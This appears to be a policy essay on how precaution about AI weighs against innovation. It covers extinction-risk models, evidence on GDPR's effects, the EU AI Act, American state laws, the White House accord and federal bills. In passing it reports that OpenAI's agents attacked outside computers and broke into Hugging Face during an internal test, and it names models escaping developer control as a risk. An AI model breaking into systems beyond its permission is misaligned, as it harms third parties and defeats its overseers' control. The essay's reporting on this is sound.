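Testing before release works well for drugs and buildings. Gans thinks it works less well when the effects depend on how people respond, as with a new social media algorithm or students using AI for homework. The paper is mainly about familiar harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Waiting to discover a harm through use would be dangerous if it could kill millions the first time it happened. A government could therefore accept both arguments, allowing the early release of an AI tutor but holding back a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

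Neither model accounts for whether safety researchers would use the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* examines the pacing of AI development when it is uncertain how productive that research will be. This matters because a pause has downsides even if it produces no useful research or test results.

### How much risk of extinction growth could justify

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an irreversible harm. In its model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a risk of human extinction, and society has to decide how many years to continue.

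Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his model, society should continue while the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by this ratio, which is six at the start. If growth is 10 percent, society should continue at a risk of 1 percent, because the product is 6 percent, but stop at once at a risk of 2 percent, because the product is 12 percent. Jones made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

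Once society starts using AI, people get richer and value a year of life more. How quickly that value rises depends on γ, a measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should then use AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

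In a second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. It includes a case in which AI makes consumption infinite, and cases in which AI also halves the death rate and doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| What successful AI would bring | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
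| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth justifies so little risk when γ is 2 because well-being then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, where death counts as 0, an average American today is at 6 and the ceiling is 7. Moving to the ceiling at once would be worth a risk of about 14 percent if incomes would otherwise stay still. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring people closer to the ceiling without AI, which reduces the acceptable risk to about 7 percent. Longer lives justify more risk because they directly offset the danger of death.

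Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. It lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy a longer future. But if AI also lengthens lives, all those generations benefit, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. That result is a reason to be wary of using the model to set policy. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse.

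Jones also points out that poorer people may rationally accept more risk than richer ones, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Governments might then want AI to develop at different speeds even if they agreed on the danger. This would make a coordinated pause harder to negotiate with poorer countries, even if they did not fear exclusion.

The original model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer while waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension written for people in the effective altruism movement, examines how long society should pause before deploying AI. In August 2025 its author reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice, so these answers are evidently sensitive to details.

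In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how much to spend on reducing the risk rather than whether to use or stop AI. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger would arrive over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the model's scenarios, at least 1 percent is justified, even without counting the benefit to future generations. An early draft by Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

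Both sides can find some support in this result, because a government could spend far more on safety research without stopping development. But if that spending cannot make AI safe enough in time, the government would again have to consider a pause.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Thierer starts from the claim that people discover what a technology is good for, and how it fails, mostly by trying it. A ban on trying it prevents the failures but also stops people from learning from them, including about safety. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued similarly in 1988 that a society that tolerates small errors becomes better at handling large ones. Thierer's essay for the Technology Liberation Front draws on the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for interrupting the learning curve in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Gans's model supports this part of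 Thierer's case when people learn through use and can reverse what they have done.

A second argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that officials lack much of the information they need. Information about costs and uses is scattered among millions of people, and much of it does not exist until they try the product, so a regulator who must approve an invention in advance has to guess. Officials also have a reason to guess cautiously, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a benefit they blocked.

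Established companies can also turn rules to their advantage. They have lawyers, lobbyists and money for compliance, which a new competitor may lack. They can ask for safety rules they already meet, and the public may mistake this for responsibility. Thierer also blames special interests and activists for delays, and quotes scholars who find the precautionary principle vague in all its forms. An inventor who doesn't know what proof an official will accept may give up before applying.

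Thierer's case is weakest for the harms that most worry advocates of a pause, because he makes exceptions for irreversible or catastrophic harm. They can accept his whole argument as it applies to ordinary software and still argue that frontier AI belongs among the exceptions.

Critics also question whether trial and error is fair to the people harmed by the errors. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, objects that permissionless innovation casts government as the enemy of innovation, even though lightly regulated AI has already caused social and democratic harm. Courts can compensate people who can show who injured them, but they do much less about harm spread across a whole electorate, and nothing after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible.

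Officials and companies both have limited knowledge. A developer knows its model better than any official does, but it knows less about the effects on people who are not its customers and may have little financial reason to find out. A similar lack of incentive leads companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model to adopt new technology too early, even though they know everything the government knows. Requiring developers to publish test results would give officials some of the information they lack without asking them to predict the future.

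Company influence is a reason to design rules carefully rather than to have none, since large companies can also lobby against regulation. Exempting small developers would help keep the market open. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that detailed rules give companies little incentive to find new ways of complying. A general duty to keep a model secure leaves more room for new methods, but companies may find it harder to know when they have done enough.

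*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights (2025)* argues that regulation and innovation are not alternatives. It says good rules prevent irreparable harm before it spreads, protect investment and create public trust, as they have in aviation and medicine. That may be true, but a particular rule can still do more harm than good, and whether regulation reduces innovation in practice has to be measured.

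### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that affects both approaches. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the worked example, early tests would reveal little, but a smaller share of the loss could be reversed later.

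Supporters of precaution use the dilemma to argue for acting before society becomes dependent. Opponents answer that rules written in ignorance will be bad, and that rules, like technologies, are hard to remove. Collingridge himself advised keeping options open by favoring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct. In a related proposal for AI, Gans suggests that governments could fund research into several designs, so that an alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful.

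Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the dilemma to AI law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were foreseeable but their exact form was not, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the main risks. Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the effort. The company therefore supported transparency laws first, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Legislators can later use that information to write more precise rules.

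Amodei argued that the time for more precise rules had come. The main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. Amodei proposed regulating the most powerful models like airplanes, with qualified outsiders required to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release only if one of these four risks was unacceptable, and there would be safeguards against political favoritism.

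For technologies that AI helps to develop, such as medicines, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position. He worries more that regulators will be too slow, since drugs typically take seven to eight years to get approved. He wants agencies to prepare standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and clinical experiments. The two positions are consistent if AI-designed drugs remain a familiar kind of product that doctors can withdraw, while frontier models pose dangers regulators have never handled.

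Amodei has a commercial interest in these proposals. Anthropic sells frontier models, can afford extensive testing, and already does much of what the law would require, so smaller rivals might find compliance harder. The essay's main example of danger is also evidence of how capable Anthropic's product is. But the testing requirement would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare small developers, and it would let the government block Anthropic's own releases. Results from testers not paid by any developer would be better evidence of the danger than the company's account.

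Under the proposal to tighten rules as evidence grows, a rule may arrive after the harm if legislators start drafting it only when the danger is clear. Amodei partly acknowledges this weakness. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he judges even the early moves toward regulation in 2026 to be at least a year behind the technology. Legislators could instead pass a law early that takes effect only when tests show a particular capability, much like a conditional pause. Such a law would leave developers free until then, but legislators would have to know in advance which tests to use, and Amodei says they lacked that kind of knowledge in 2024.

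## What studies find about regulation's effect on innovation

A rule can change how much innovation there is, what kind it is, and who does it. If a new law leads a start-up to drop an experimental product and a large company to improve an existing one, the amount of innovation may stay the same, but the work is less experimental and is done by a bigger firm. In public debate, people often treat evidence of one of these changes as evidence of the others.

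Much of the quantitative evidence comes from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using data about people in the EU. Violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never came

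The most widely quoted result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, so the missing apps included many that people would have used. The paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any value they place on privacy.

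The study has no real control group, because apps also disappeared outside the EU. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did 38 to 50 percent of those from six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues therefore rely mostly on timing.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed another cause for the drop in apps on Google's store. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that developers had not updated for recent versions of Android. This was its first large cleanup in ten years, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day several weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number on its store showed no similar drop.

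The cleanup seriously weakens the finding about apps that disappeared, which accounted for only about 3 percent of usage anyway. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because their number also fell by about half on Apple's store. The GDPR may have caused much of that fall, but nobody can say how much without a comparison to developers it did not affect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

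The law may also have had some of its intended effect. The share of new apps asking for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50 to 44 percent, although it was already falling before the law.

### Venture investment across the Atlantic

Studies of venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, make a better comparison. They measure how investment in European start-ups changed after May 2018 and subtract the change in the United States over the same period. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarizes the first of these studies, which used deals from January 2014 to April 2019. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) then examined which investors had pulled back. Their data included nearly 100,000 deals, according to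 ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy. A later version with the same title, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not.

| Study | Deals in Europe | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 study | All venture deals | −26.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | Deals led by US investors | −20.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | Deals by EU investors | −13.0%, not statistically significant |
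| Jin and colleagues | Deals with US but no EU investors, in data-heavy industries | −19.2% |

The added comparison makes the last result the most convincing. If some other event in 2018 had put investors off European start-ups in general, it should have hurt both kinds of industry about equally.

These are relative changes, so they can overstate what Europe lost. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals, and investors move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals but now has 18 percent fewer than the United States. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, though more slowly than it might have. Investment is also an input to innovation, and some of the start-ups that went without it might have failed anyway. Two of the researchers acknowledged support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy institute, in the June 2025 version.

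The effect on ties between countries was mixed. American investors led fewer European deals, but joint deals between EU and American investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly with the Americans as junior partners. Some foreign investors responded to the unfamiliar law by looking for a local partner instead of leaving.

### Fewer new products, more improved ones

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) examines what companies invented, which venture deals do not show. It uses Germany's regular innovation survey from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said that data protection rules affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said the rules did not.

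Total innovation did not change significantly. However, the share of sales from products that were new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share from products new to the market fell by 0.9 points. Small and young firms accounted for most of the shift. Blind and colleagues think the law made firms reorganize their data, which helped them improve existing products but used up resources they needed for new ones.

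Martin and von Grafenstein's 2026 research review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that firms may have changed their products just to comply. The survey would have counted these changes as innovations even if customers gained nothing. The German study also relies on managers' own views of whether the rules affected them, and it covers only the first three years.

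Martin and von Grafenstein concluded that the GDPR significantly harms innovation in Europe, though they had expected to find modest effects. Most of the measured effects are small, however. A study of AI patents, for example, found that after 2017 EU companies patented 1.5 percent less in methods that need a lot of data and 1.6 percent more in methods that need little.

Surveys of German companies suggest more harm, but the results vary with who conducts them. In 2024, 52 percent of companies told Bitkom, the digital industry's association, that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. In a survey of information businesses by the research institute ZEW, 24 percent said it hindered or prevented their use of AI. Both figures had risen over time, so studies that end in 2020 or 2021 may miss part of the effect. However, managers who blame a law for a failed project may be wrong about the cause.

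The review also rejects some evidence that would support its own position. One study found that by 2020 European firms stored 26 percent less data with a cloud provider than American firms did, relative to earlier trends. The GDPR is a poor explanation for most of this gap, because the gap was largest among manufacturers, which use relatively little personal data, and because American companies were investing heavily in AI at the time.

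Some of the harm to innovation may come from confusion over the rules. The law firm Clifford Chance describes research that attributes part of the uncertainty to national regulators interpreting the rules differently. In Finland, the GDPR did not reduce research using medical registries, but a later national law did. Governments might therefore be able to reduce the harm without giving up the protection.

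### French firms that stay below 50 employees

French labor rules become stricter at a fixed company size, which allows a different kind of comparison. In the years studied, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen examined 182,347 firms, which started with 10 to 100 employees, from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dropped among firms just below 50 employees.

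Firms of that size might have differed from others for some unrelated reason. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied how firms responded to growth in foreign demand for their exports, which usually leads to more patents. Among about 20,600 exporting manufacturers, those with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting much less than the rest. They seem to have passed up inventions that would have made them grow past the threshold.

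Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7 percent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The dip below 50 employees appears directly in the data, but the 5.7 percent comes from a model of how all French firms would behave without the rules. That estimate also leaves out any benefits to workers.

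The French rules reduced only minor inventions, while the GDPR seems to have reduced major ones. This makes sense, because a French firm with 49 employees has little reason to cross the threshold for a small improvement, but a breakthrough would be worth the extra obligations. The GDPR instead takes up money, staff and data that a firm would need to develop something new. Other research on labor law is mixed. One comparison of multinational companies found that job protection reduced major inventions, while a study of American states found that it increased innovation. An estimate of one rule's effect is therefore a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of another's.

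### When rules lead to inventions

In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can make firms more innovative and more competitive, because managers overlook savings until a rule forces them to examine how they work. This idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, combines the modest claim that regulation leads to more innovation with the more ambitious claim that firms gain more from that innovation than they spend on complying.

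The evidence from environmental regulation is mixed. Blind and colleagues cite a 2013 review that supports the modest claim, at least in the long run, and a broader 2016 review of regulation that was inconclusive. Even a rise in patents for cleaner technology would not show that regulation increased innovation overall, because firms may have cut other research to fund it. The evidence also may not apply to AI, because firms can measure pollution more reliably than the safety of an AI model.

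One example of the Porter effect comes from the GDPR. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more business in Europe had invested more in AI five years after the law took effect. The law may have forced them to organize their data, which AI also requires. Eleven companies are far too few to support a general conclusion, and few European firms are as rich as these.

The GDPR also created a market for compliance software. American firms came to dominate that market, so the European regulation increased innovation mostly in the United States.

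A rule can also push a whole industry toward one design. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of nuclear power. American researchers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but in 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission began accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts". Reactors cooled with ordinary water then came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. The US Navy had already chosen that design for submarines, so regulation was probably only part of the reason.

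### Do safeguards raise trust and adoption?

There is only weak evidence for a claim that supporters of regulation often make, that people will use a technology more if they trust the rules around it. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one study that tested whether the GDPR increased trust, and its result was negative. In two interview studies, people said they valued having their data stored in Europe, but neither study shows that this changed what they used. People regularly use products from companies they say they distrust.

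In one more encouraging case, the GDPR required a well-known company to ask its customers for consent again. The share agreeing to some data collection rose from 57 to 72 percent, and sales went up. But fewer than 5 percent agreed to share their location or let other companies have their data. A safeguard may therefore help a company that customers already know but do little for a start-up that needs to buy data from others. The case also concerns privacy, and people may respond differently to evidence that an AI system is safe.

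### What the AI Act might cost

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, some of its most important provisions apply only from August 2026, and a later law has changed other deadlines. Most cost estimates for the act are therefore forecasts that depend heavily on their assumptions.

The best-known cost estimate is €31 billion over five years, from a 2021 study by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) explains that the study included the cost of setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking a company's work. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff called including this cost misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. The other main disagreement was over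 how many AI systems the law would classify as high-risk.

An invented example shows how much such assumptions matter. If 10,000 companies each had to set up a system for €250,000, the total would be €2.5 billion. If nine in ten already had one, the total would be €250 million. If, in addition, only a quarter as many companies had high-risk products, it would be about €63 million, one-fortieth of the first figure.

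The €31 billion figure is still in use, for example in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which gives the industry's view. The article also cites the German AI Association's estimate of €300,000 in annual operating costs for a company. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes an estimate for small firms, but that estimate starts from the Commission's cost model and so is not an independent check on it.

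The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) looked at large general-purpose models, which are closer to the subject of a pause. It estimated that even the strictest version of the Act then under discussion would add 0.07 to 1.34 percent to the investment in each model. The Future Society was recommending stricter rules, just as the industry groups wanted lighter ones.

The high and low estimates can both be right. A cost of €300,000 a year would take 30 percent of a start-up's €1 million annual budget, but only 0.03 percent of a developer's €1 billion budget. The act could therefore reduce the number of small firms selling high-risk products while having little effect on how many frontier models companies build.

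Europeans have also had to wait for some AI products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries, because Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features for iPhones in the EU and blamed competition law. The AI Act caused neither delay, and both affected access to the products rather than their invention.

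### Why Europe is behind in AI

No European company is among the leaders in generative AI. In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests that early regulation is to blame, writing that the gap "seems to speak for itself." But he offers no data on the cause, and he also thinks the United States regulates too little and too late.

The AI Act cannot have been the original cause of the gap, because it became law in August 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Regulation may still have widened the gap, since the GDPR applied from 2018 and investors could have reacted to the first draft of the AI Act in 2021. But Google had already bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, in 2014.

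A shortage of capital is at least as good an explanation. Jia and colleagues report that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11.

The field's estimates also suggest roughly how much of this gap the GDPR could explain. If the law reduced the number of deals by 26 percent and left their size unchanged, the EU would have invested about 0.27 percent of GDP without the law, closing a seventh of the gap. If it also reduced the average deal by 34 percent, the largest estimate in the review, the EU would have invested about 0.41 percent, closing two-fifths of the gap but still leaving most of it. Both estimates are probably too high, because they apply the effect to years before the law existed and treat a relative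 loss as an absolute one.

Market size also affects innovation. The EU has nearly half a billion consumers, but companies expanding from one member country to another face different languages and national rules. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favors open markets, cites International Monetary Fund data showing that service firms face twice the costs of other firms when expanding across borders within the EU. It argues that changing the GDPR would not be enough. Some of these barriers are regulations, but they protect national markets and have little to do with precaution about technology.

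The GDPR created demand for compliance software instead of restricting supply, and European firms knew the law well, but American firms still won the market. Researchers who interviewed people in the industry blamed Europe's fragmented market, limited demand and weak technology and venture capital sectors. If those weaknesses held Europe back where regulation helped, they probably also hold it back in AI.

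Energy and talent are harder to judge as causes of Europe's lag. Industrial electricity costs two to three times as much in the EU as in the United States, which discourages companies from building data centers there. But a European developer can rent computers abroad, so energy prices explain the location of data centers better than the location of AI companies. China and the United States together employed three-quarters of the authors at the 2025 conference that Carnegie China studied, leaving a quarter for Europe and everywhere else. Researchers tend to go where the money and computers are, so this may be a result of Europe's lag as much as a cause.

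Comparing EU countries would help separate these causes, because the countries share the same laws but differ in capital, energy prices and enforcement. If AI companies did equally badly in all of them, regulation would look more important.

### What carries over to limits on frontier AI

The findings on apps, consent and trust concern rules on the use of products and data, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a limit on training. Estimates of compliance costs are not much more helpful, because the main drawback of a pause would be the delay to new models rather than paperwork. None of these studies measures the harm that a limit might prevent.

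The French result probably applies to AI, since many proposals would regulate training only above some amount of computing power. Developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, as French firms stayed below 50 employees. A ban on larger runs is meant to have this effect, but if crossing the threshold only triggered safety tests, developers might build many models slightly below it to avoid them.

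The small shift in AI patents after 2017 gives some support to the concern that limiting computing power would push developers toward methods that need less of it.

Bryan and Teodoridis make the related objection that limiting model size could block safety research, because larger models may be easier to control and understand. They wrote in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, and greater capability did not make those agents safe. The objection still has some force against a long pause if researchers can study certain dangers only in more capable models.

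The venture capital studies are the most relevant to the fear that restraint drives work abroad. American investors invested less in Europe even though a start-up could not escape the GDPR by moving, since the law covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU. A company could avoid a national limit on training by training its models abroad, so a unilateral pause might drive away more investment than the GDPR did. In a coordinated pause, investors who wanted to fund larger training runs would have fewer countries to choose from.

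## How regulators have tried to balance protection and innovation

Legislators have had to decide how to regulate AI before economists could measure the effects. Nearly all legislators say they want both safety and innovation, so how they balanced the two is easier to see in the details of their laws, such as how large a developer must be before a rule applies and whether the developer must act before or after releasing a product.

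### Europe sorts AI by risk

The EU's AI Act sorts most AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. High-risk uses, including screening job applicants and judging who can repay a loan, are legal, but the company selling the system must manage its risks, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at an AI-made image. The Act adds no obligations for most other uses, such as spam filtering.

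General-purpose models have no single use, so the Act treats them separately. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. The Commission can also order a model off the European market.

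In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing part of the Act, largely because the technical standards companies needed to comply with it were not ready. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that Parliament approved the changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. National governments approved them on June 29. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

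According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the Act's list of high-risk uses now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers "nudification" tools, which make fake naked pictures of real people without their consent.

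The delay weakens protection even after the rules start to apply, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the same tool to private employers after the deadline without complying with the high-risk rules.

Europe's delay of the AI Act applies to hiring and lending software, but not to the frontier models that a pause would cover. ComplexDiscovery noted before the Omnibus took effect that the AI Office's full enforcement role would still begin on August 2, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider role for the office among the changes.

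### Transparency laws in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers release models without permission but requires them to disclose how they handle the dangers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such risks.

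A company breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. If the company promised in that framework to pause if a model became too dangerous, the state could enforce the promise. But the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a reason. It also has a motive to promise little, since it can be fined only for breaking promises it has made. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

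New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers also replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that will evaluate large developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

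These fines are small for the companies they cover. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The largest EU fine for the same company would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the first American law to require audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

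Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three laws apply to any developer whose models can be used by people in the states that passed them, which includes nearly every major frontier developer in the world. It also cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold should keep the number of companies with the heaviest duties much smaller.

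Transparency laws do little to slow innovation, because developers can still release models when they choose. The laws inform the public about dangers but don't ensure that anyone will act on that information.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. An executive order of June 2, 2026, asked frontier companies to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the White House shelved it after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lobbied against it. The government kept the details of the review confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish them.

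Ten days after that order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two newest models. Companies may have agreed to later requests partly because they had seen what officials could do without their consent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, signed by Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and an internal team confirms that this monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty.

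The signatories have until December 31 to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the signatories also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027.

If the companies keep to this schedule, outside auditors will start work about three months after the signing, compared with at least 18 months after the governor's signature in Illinois. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the companies will write the standards together. A company could also quit, and developers that never signed have made no commitments under the accord.

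### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. By early December 2026, three major bills had each proposed a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two other proposals are narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that Anthropic has shown to legislators.

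| Proposal | Who examines the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, issue emergency orders to halt |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
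| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, whom developers may pay | Ask a federal judge to suspend a model |

The MONITOR Act is the proposal closest to the rules for medicines. A developer would have to wait for approval even if nobody had evidence that its model was dangerous. This would protect people from harms that testers can find in time, but it would also delay every harmless model. Under the other proposals, a model could go on sale unless somebody objected, so a dangerous model would be released if an evaluator missed the danger.

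Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for intervention. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only a federal judge in Washington could then halt a model. That would protect companies from a politically motivated order like the one Anthropic may feel it received in June, but going to court would also take time that an emergency might not allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

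The Kill Switch Act has the largest fines, up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes events during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

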